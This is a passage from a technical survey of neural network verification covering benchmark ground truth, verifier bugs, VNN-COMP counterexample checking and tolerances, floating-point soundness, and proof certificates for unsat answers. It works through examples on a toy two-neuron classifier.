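| One ReLU in each pair never exceeds the other | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Attention scores keep their order | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |
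| One attention weight dominates | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Polynomial boundary stays outside the box | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |

### False sat answers and labels that rest on a search

Marabou also returned sat on five of these instances, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. Some instances use 99.9% of the exact critical radius, which leaves almost no margin. For the two-neuron classifier from the hand calculation, whose critical radius is 0.7, this would give a radius of 0.6993 and a smallest margin of 0.0014. A tool that accepts slight violations of the constraints can then report an invalid counterexample.

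The labels of the polynomial networks are not analytically proven, although the paper describes all its labels that way. The constructor for these networks picks a point on the decision boundary, places the box just beside it, and then has to rule out that another part of the boundary enters the box. In the experiments, an optimiser searched for such a part from 50 random starting points, and the instance counted as robust if the search failed. That is the same kind of evidence as a failed attack. α,β-CROWN has since proved 16 of the 22 instances, but the labels of the other polynomial instances remain less certain than those in the rest of the set.

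The exact-radius labels depend on an integer-programming solver. The encoding is exact, but the solver's arithmetic may not be, which matters most when the radius is within a fraction of a percent of the limit.

The researchers found the most serious error when they used the exact-radius constructor to make sat instances, by choosing radii slightly above the critical one. A popular open-source verifier, which they left unnamed for anonymous review, returned unsat on some of these instances. It handled "or" incorrectly because, in a preliminary step that used integer programming, it checked the alternatives one by one and returned the result for the last.

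In a three-class problem, suppose class B can beat the correct class A, but class C can't. If the file lists B first, the verifier finds that B can win, then finds that C can't, and wrongly reports unsat. If there are nine incorrect classes and only one can win, the verifier's answer is wrong unless that class comes last. The developers have corrected the code.

### Measuring why an instance is hard

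A timeout doesn't show what made an instance difficult, so Troxell and colleagues calculate five numbers for each instance, which they call its difficulty profile. The last column gives the values for the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.5, assuming evenly spread samples that include the worst point.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin among sampled inputs | how close the instance is to failing | 0.4 |
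| Gap between that margin and the interval-arithmetic bound, divided by the margin | how loose simple bounds are | (0.4 + 0.6)/0.4 = 2.5 |
| Share of ReLUs that are unstable | how many neurons might need a split | 1 |
| Logarithm of the number of different gradients among the samples | how many linear pieces the box contains | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Effective gradient dimension | how many inputs affect the margin at once | 1.25 |

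The last number comes from squaring the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and dividing by the sum of the squared entries. The classifier has four linear pieces of equal area. The result is 0 where both ReLUs are inactive, 2 on the two pieces where exactly one is active, and 1 where both are active and the output depends only on x₁. The average over the four pieces is 1.25.

The profile suggests that two older benchmarks of trained networks are hard for different reasons. In MNIST_fc, a set of 90 instances on fully connected digit classifiers, the last 16 have relative gaps of at least 200,000, far above all the others, so loose bounds are the likely problem. In oval21, seven instances that at most two verifiers could solve have effective dimensions above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. The numbers also interact, since the share of unstable ReLUs had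 little influence on how often verifiers timed out when the effective dimension was small. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the five numbers fully explain running times.

### Which mistakes each test set can catch

A program that prints "unsat" for every instance would get a perfect score on VeriStress-GT but would be wrong on half of SAT ReLU and on all 206 planted instances in SoundnessBench. An error count also means little without the number of instances solved, since a program that always prints "unknown" makes no errors.

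Test sets whose known answers are all unsat can't expose a false unsat, and a verifier with a bug that causes false unsats can even score higher on them. If a fault makes bounds too optimistic, as the average-pooling error could, the verifier closes branches sooner and solves more robust instances. The faulty "or" also gives the right answer whenever every alternative is impossible. Finding both bugs required instances with known counterexamples.

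Instances known to be unsat measure how well a verifier can prove robustness, without the risk that some of its unsat answers are wrong. They also expose false sat answers, although running the reported counterexample through the network usually exposes those on any benchmark.

SAT ReLU includes both sat and unsat instances, but all its networks have the same simple structure. They contain no convolution, pooling or attention, so testing on them would not have revealed the average-pooling bug or Marabou's errors on transformers.

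### Do artificial instances predict results on trained networks?

Artificial networks can be good enough for finding bugs. Zhou and colleagues compare testing with their small networks to fuzzing, in which programmers feed software unusual inputs to make it fail. A verifier that miscalculates an average-pooling layer will do so whether the weights were learned from photographs or generated at random. Small networks also let more verifiers finish and return answers that can be checked. But they can't reveal faults that appear only with large images or long chains of rounded calculations.

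For ranking verifiers, the evidence is less encouraging. Troxell and colleagues ran the same five tools on MNIST_fc and oval21:

| Test set | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStress-GT, 225 instances | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 102 |
| MNIST_fc, 90 | 41 | 35 | 47 | 38 | 37 |
| oval21, 30 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

(nnenum's results by constructor add up to 105, not 102, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

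NeuralSAT came second on the artificial instances but last on MNIST_fc. Marabou came fourth on the artificial instances, partly because it couldn't process 57 of them, but first on oval21. Rankings also differed between the two sets of trained networks, with PyRAT first on MNIST_fc and fourth on oval21. A ranking from any one of these sets applies mainly to networks like the ones in it.

Verifiers' results also varied between benchmarks in the 2026 competition. NNV proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas in SAT ReLU but 130 of the 139 unsat instances on the ACAS Xu networks. NeuralSAT answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly, but the organisers marked 86 of its results as incorrect on safeNLP, a benchmark of trained sentence classifiers.

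## How a sat answer and an unsat answer are checked

Most instances have no known answer, so users have to judge a verifier's result by the evidence that comes with it. That evidence is a counterexample for a sat answer and a written proof for an unsat answer, but few verifiers produce proofs.

### Rerunning the counterexample

In VNN-COMP, a tool that answers sat has to save its counterexample to a file, which should contain the input and the scores the network gives it. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 some tools left out the scores or gave scores that differed from the organisers' own calculation. The organisers therefore ignored all reported scores and recomputed them by running each input through the network with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files.

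This simple check can go wrong at the edge of the box, where attacks find many of their counterexamples. At ε = 0.8, the input (0.8, 0) is a counterexample for the two-neuron classifier. But the 32-bit number nearest to 0.8 is about 0.800000012, so a tool that stores the input in 32-bit numbers and writes out the stored value reports a point just outside the box. The tool can avoid this by moving the point inwards, for example to (0.79, 0), where class B's score is still higher by 0.18.

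When every counterexample lies close to the edge, a tool has less room to do this. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints within a fixed tolerance.

### Two contradictory answers that both passed

Relaxing the constraints of an unsat instance by a tolerance can make it sat. At ε = 0.69999, for example, the smallest margin of the two-neuron classifier is 1.4 − 1.39998 = 0.00002, so the network is robust and unsat is the correct answer for the instance as written.

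Suppose the organisers allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on both inputs and scores. A second tool answers sat and reports the input (0.69999, 0). Class B's score there is 1.39998, which is 0.00002 below class A's, so the counterexample passes within the tolerance. A third tool reports (0.7, 0), where the classes tie. This point is 0.00001 outside the box, so it passes too. Both sat answers and the unsat answer therefore count as correct. The same conflict can arise at any radius from 0.69985 up to the threshold of 0.7.

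An input tolerance can matter much more in other networks. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 1/255, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ widens the box by about 2.6% in every direction. If a network's margin changes a thousand times as fast as its input, moving the input by 10⁻⁴ can change the margin by 0.1.

In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They kept a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the scores, but put results that depend on it in a separate class. The table applies the new rule to the two-neuron classifier.

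| ε | Reported input | In the box? | f_B − f_A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.79, 0) | yes | 0.18 | correct |
| 0.69999 | (0.69999, 0) | yes | −0.00002 | correct with tolerance |
| 0.69999 | (0.7, 0) | no | 0 | incorrect |
| 0.69999 | (0.6, 0) | yes | −0.2 | incorrect |

A result that is only "correct with tolerance" does not establish that the instance is sat, so another tool can't lose points for answering unsat because of it. Ladner and colleagues describe its score inconsistently. They write that only exact counterexamples received the regular score for a sat answer, but also that results correct with tolerance received "full points". Either way, the organisers did not penalise such results.

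The organisers ran every check on a CPU with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0. This makes the results reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also introduces rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the decision boundary might pass in one software environment and fail in another.

### A counterexample that came after the scoring

Under the competition's rules, a correct sat answer earns no points without a counterexample. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), reports that α,β-CROWN answered sat and CGDTest answered unsat on the 20th property in a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft equipment. CGDTest is a testing tool that searches for inputs by gradient descent, and the organisers found that it often answered unsat when counterexamples existed.

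α,β-CROWN was right, but the version in the competition had not saved its counterexample to disk. Its developers supplied one after the scoring, which settled the true answer. The organisers still applied the penalty, which was 100 points that year.

The mistake moved α,β-CROWN from second place to third on this benchmark, though it still won the competition. It scored 612 points, behind nnenum with 727 and MN-BaB with 715. Without the penalty, and with ten points for the correct answer, it would have scored at least 722.

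This strict rule heavily penalises a tool with a faulty output routine, but the organisers have no better way to decide. If they had accepted α,β-CROWN's answer without a counterexample, they would have had to accept every other unsupported sat answer. The rule affected Agate far more in 2026, when the bug that corrupted its counterexamples contributed to 955 incorrect results in the regular track and Agate finished with a score of zero.

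### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Most verifiers analyze an idealized network that computes with exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its results, so an input may be a counterexample for one network but not the other.

On a computer that keeps only two significant digits, the result for the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.69 can depend on the order of operations. In exact arithmetic the order makes no difference, and the smallest margin is 1.4 − 1.38 = 0.02, so the network is robust. At the input (0.69, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 0.69. If the computer adds them first, it gets 1.38 and rounds this to 1.4, which produces a tie and counts as a counterexample. If it subtracts them from 1.4 one at a time, it gets 0.71 and then 0.02, so class A wins.

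Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, so in a network this small the problem appears only when the margin is around 10⁻⁷ or less. Larger networks perform millions of operations, and their rounding errors can add up to more than that.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for the ideal network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. Those outputs depend on the number format, the hardware, the software libraries and how many inputs the network processes at once, because these can change the order of operations. On parallel hardware, the order can also vary between runs.

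Eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, MN-BaB and β-CROWN, were tested on networks deliberately designed to behave differently in different computing environments. None was practically sound, because each missed unsafe behaviour in at least two of the networks. The networks represent what a malicious developer might build, so the experiment doesn't show how often verifiers would miss unsafe behaviour in ordinary trained networks.

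Earlier studies had also found counterexamples for networks that complete verifiers had declared robust. Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zombori and colleagues that exploited numerical errors in the solvers some verifiers rely on. Another 2021 study, by Jia and Rinard, used differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

More precise arithmetic can remove errors in the verifier itself, but the proof would still be about the ideal network. For the proof to cover the deployed network, the verifier has to account for how that network computes. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic can do this if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. On the imaginary two-digit computer, such a verifier would add h₁ and h₂ first, as the network does. It would round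 the upper bound on their sum up to 1.4 and so couldn't rule out the tie at (0.69, 0).

If the order is unknown or changes between runs, this guarantee no longer holds. A verifier would then have to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as an alternative, but they do not offer a practically sound verifier.

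A sat answer is easier to transfer to the deployed network than an unsat answer. A user can run the counterexample on the actual device and software and see which class the network predicts, but no comparable test exists for an unsat answer.

### Refuting a case with one weighted sum

A proof of an unsat answer has to show that no closed case contains a counterexample. Once a case contains only linear constraints, Farkas' lemma provides a compact way to do so, because whenever linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The weights on inequalities can't be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

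The hand proof at ε = 0.5 closed three cases, and a counterexample in any of them needs f_B ≥ 1.4. The table shows what that condition becomes in each case and which other constraints contradict it.

| Closed case | A counterexample needs | Other constraints and their weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | h₂ ≥ 1.4 | 1 × [h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2], ½ × [x₁ ≤ 0.5], ½ × [−x₂ ≤ 0.5] | 1.4 ≤ 1 |
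| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.4 | 1 × [x₁ ≤ 0.5], 1 × [x₂ ≤ 0.5] | 1.4 ≤ 1 |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2x₁ ≥ 1.4 | 2 × [x₁ ≤ 0.5] | 1.4 ≤ 1 |

In the last row, for instance, doubling x₁ ≤ 0.5 gives 2x₁ ≤ 1, which contradicts 2x₁ ≥ 1.4. A verifier may need a long search to find the weights, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates of this kind to Marabou. They were not aware of any earlier neural network verifier that could prove its unsat answers. In their version, a certificate has one weight for each equation, and the checker works out the weights for the bounds. With both neurons active, the classifier has five equations, each written here so that the left side is zero:

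- x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
- x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0
- z₁ − h₁ = 0
- z₂ − h₂ = 0
- h₁ + h₂ − f_B = 0

The certificate is the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Adding the equations with these weights gives 2x₁ − f_B = 0. The checker computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds. Since x₁ is at most 0.5 and f_B is at least 1.4, that value is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The left side cannot equal zero, so the case has no solution.

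The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the weights. Weights on equations can be any numbers, and bad ones just fail to produce a contradiction. The certificate often remains valid despite small errors. If rounding changed the first weight from 1 to 0.99, the largest value would be −0.39 instead of −0.4, and the certificate would still be valid. At ε = 0.69999, however, the largest value is only −0.00002, and an error of more than about 0.0014% in the same weight would invalidate the certificate.

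### From closed cases to a whole proof

Marabou obtains the weights with little extra computation. Its simplex algorithm only adds multiples of equations to other equations, so Marabou can record how each new equation came from the original ones. When an equation leads to a contradiction, its record is the certificate.

Modern verifiers also tighten the variables' bounds as they run, often many thousands of times. Saving a separate proof for each new bound would take too much memory, and most of these bounds may not be used in the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of weights for every variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When the verifier tightens a bound, a new list replaces the old one, so the memory for these lists doesn't grow with the number of tightenings.

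Some bounds follow from the definition of the ReLU rather than from a sum of equations. For example, if a ReLU's output can't exceed 5, neither can its input. Marabou records each such step as a lemma, with the rule that justifies it. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

The complete proof is a tree with the same splits as the verifier's search. The checker has to confirm four things:

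1. The first node contains the right network and property.
2. Every split covers both states of a ReLU, active and inactive.
3. Every lemma follows from one of the permitted rules.
4. The weighted sum in every closed case is a contradiction.

A proof with even one missing branch is invalid, so the second step would detect a verifier that skipped branches. One of the deliberately faulty versions that passed the SoundnessBench tests had this fault.

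The checker also avoids division. This helps because a computer can represent sums and products of stored binary numbers exactly if it uses enough digits, but a quotient such as 1/3 needs infinitely many.

### Marabou's proofs for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, 180 queries in total. Marabou returned unsat on 113 of them, and its proofs contained more than 1.46 million closed cases, or about 13,000 per proof.

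The checker rejected the certificates for 77 of those cases, about one in 19,000. For 97 of the 113 queries, every certificate was valid. Most of the other 16 had only a few failures each, but one had many. The researchers suspect that numerical problems in that query itself caused them.

An unsat answer may still be correct when its certificate is rejected, because the recorded weights can fail to prove that a case has no solution even when it has none. Isac and colleagues passed each of the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver that uses sound arithmetic. cvc5 found each one unsat in less than 20 seconds, so all of Marabou's unsat answers were confirmed.

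The solver was this quick because each closed case is much simpler than the original query. Isac and colleagues suggest dividing the work this way more generally, using a fast verifier for most of the search and a slower, more precise solver for the cases that need it.

Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original query. The experiments were run with some of Marabou's bound-tightening components switched off, because those components could not yet produce proofs. A user who wants a proof therefore also loses whatever speed those components would have added, which the 5.7% does not include.

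The proofs also take up more space than a counterexample, which for an ACAS Xu network consists of five numbers. With 300 hidden neurons and five outputs, such a network needs at least 305 equations. A certificate that stores one eight-byte number for each equation would take about 2.4 kilobytes. By this rough estimate, the certificates alone would take about 31 megabytes for an average query and 3.6 gigabytes for all 113 queries.

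The proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which ran before proof production started, so the checker could miss an error there. The method also supported only piecewise linear functions such as the ReLU, so it could not have produced proofs for the tanh networks and vision transformers on which SoundnessBench later exposed Marabou's false unsat answers.

### Checking the checker

A checker is also a program, so it can have bugs. But it doesn't choose splits or search for weights, so it is much smaller than a verifier and easier to inspect. Isac and colleagues propose trusting it, which is common practice for proof checkers.

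Other researchers have tried to reduce this trust further. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a Marabou proof checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The checker rebuilds the tree of cases from Marabou's file, updates the bounds at each split and tests the weights in every closed case. It accepts the proof only if every node passes.

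*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds a proof that the central part of the checker is sound, meaning that if it accepts a certificate, the corresponding verification query has no solution. The proof uses a version of Farkas' lemma stated in terms of polynomials, which is easier to prove in Imandra. A separate procedure converts Marabou's certificates into that form.

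A user who relies on such a checker no longer has to trust Marabou's code or its arithmetic. But the theorem applies only to the ideal network and the property as written, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network or mistakes in the property, such as joining two conditions with "and" instead of "or".

### Shorter proofs and smaller networks

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that the same unsat answer can have several proofs. These can differ in length. At ε = 0.5, the two-neuron classifier has one proof with three closed cases, another with two, and a third that uses a cutting plane and needs no split. The third is the shortest, but a checker can accept it only if it also has a proof that the cutting plane is valid.

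Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shortening proofs by shrinking the network first. They use a technique from CORA that removes neurons with similar bounds and puts an interval in their place. The resulting abstract network allows every output of the original and possibly some others, so if it has no counterexample, neither does the original.

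In the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.3, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.6. Removing both neurons leaves an abstract network in which f_B can take any value from 0 to 1.2. Since this is always below 1.4, the network is robust, and the proof doesn't need to include any ReLUs. At ε = 0.5, f_B can range from 0 to 2 in the abstract network. The abstract network then has a counterexample that the real one doesn't, so the verifier has to restore some detail and try again.

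The complete proof has two parts. One shows that the abstract network has no counterexample, and an existing tool such as Marabou can produce it. The other shows that the abstract network allows every output of the original network. Elboher and colleagues give the first method for proving the second part, based on the interval calculations that CORA uses to merge neurons.

Elboher and colleagues' procedure produces a proof only after a verifier has found an abstract network that is unsat, so the earlier attempts can use any fast verifier, even one that can't produce proofs. They expect the proofs to be considerably smaller because the abstract networks have fewer neurons, but they describe the paper as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later. The gain will depend on how much of a network the method can remove before false counterexamples appear.

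### Why the competition doesn't require proofs yet

In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the 13 tools received credit for about 11,200 sat answers and 13,200 unsat answers. The organisers checked the sat answers by running the inputs through the networks, but they accepted the unsat answers, including SobolBox's guesses, without proofs. NNV and n2v also include methods that offer only probabilistic guarantees.

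Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal. As evidence that research on such proofs is growing, they cite the papers by Isac and colleagues and by Elboher and colleagues, along with *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who wrote the last of these, also develop NeuralSAT. Their interest in proofs matters because NeuralSAT, like the other leading entrants, runs on a GPU, whereas Marabou's proofs come from a simplex solver on a CPU.

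In principle, the bounds that GPU tools compute already contain certificates. When α,β-CROWN passes lines back to the input, it multiplies constraints by weights and adds them up, as Farkas' lemma requires. When both neurons are active, it gets margin ≥ 1.4 − 2x₁, where the 2 is the weight on x₁ ≤ 0.5 in the table of closed cases. A tool could save its slopes α and multipliers β for every closed branch, and a checker could use them to recompute the bound with exact arithmetic.

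Elboher and colleagues identify two general obstacles to producing proofs. The proofs use a lot of memory, and verifiers have to switch off optimisations that the proof system doesn't support. Both obstacles are likely to be serious for GPU tools.

The memory needed depends on what a proof has to record. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN examined about 208,000 branches per instance on average, of which roughly half would be closed cases. If the network had 1,000 unstable ReLUs, saving one four-byte slope for each would take about 0.4 gigabytes per instance, which is manageable. But the lines also depend on the neurons' ranges, which need their own proofs. Saving separate slopes for the upper and lower bound of every neuron could take up to 8 megabytes. A verifier that recomputes the ranges in every branch could need that much for each closed case, or more than 800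 gigabytes per instance. The GPU on the machine that most entrants chose in 2026 has 24 gigabytes of memory.

Much of the leading tools' success on hard instances comes from cutting planes, clipping and learned clauses. A proof checker would need a rule for each of these techniques and for any that developers add later. A tool that had to switch them off to produce a proof would probably solve fewer instances. A competition that required proofs today might therefore favour simpler tools over those that can solve the hardest instances.

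Rounding is a limited problem because the weights in a certificate don't have to be exact, as the example with 0.99 showed. GPU tools often compute with 32-bit numbers, and PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its CPU version. But an exact checker would reject only cases where the bound is barely above zero. The verifier could tighten the bounds in these cases, split them further, or pass them to a slower solver, as Isac and colleagues did.

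Until proofs become practical, developers can at least test the intermediate steps of an unsat answer. ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks whether each result lies within the bounds it has computed. Suppose a bug in a verifier gave an upper bound of 0.8 for h₁ at ε = 0.5. The final answer would still be unsat, which is correct, so comparing answers would not reveal the bug. Running the input (0.5, 0.5) would reveal it, because h₁ is 1 there. The test can still miss a bound that is wrong only at inputs outside the sample.
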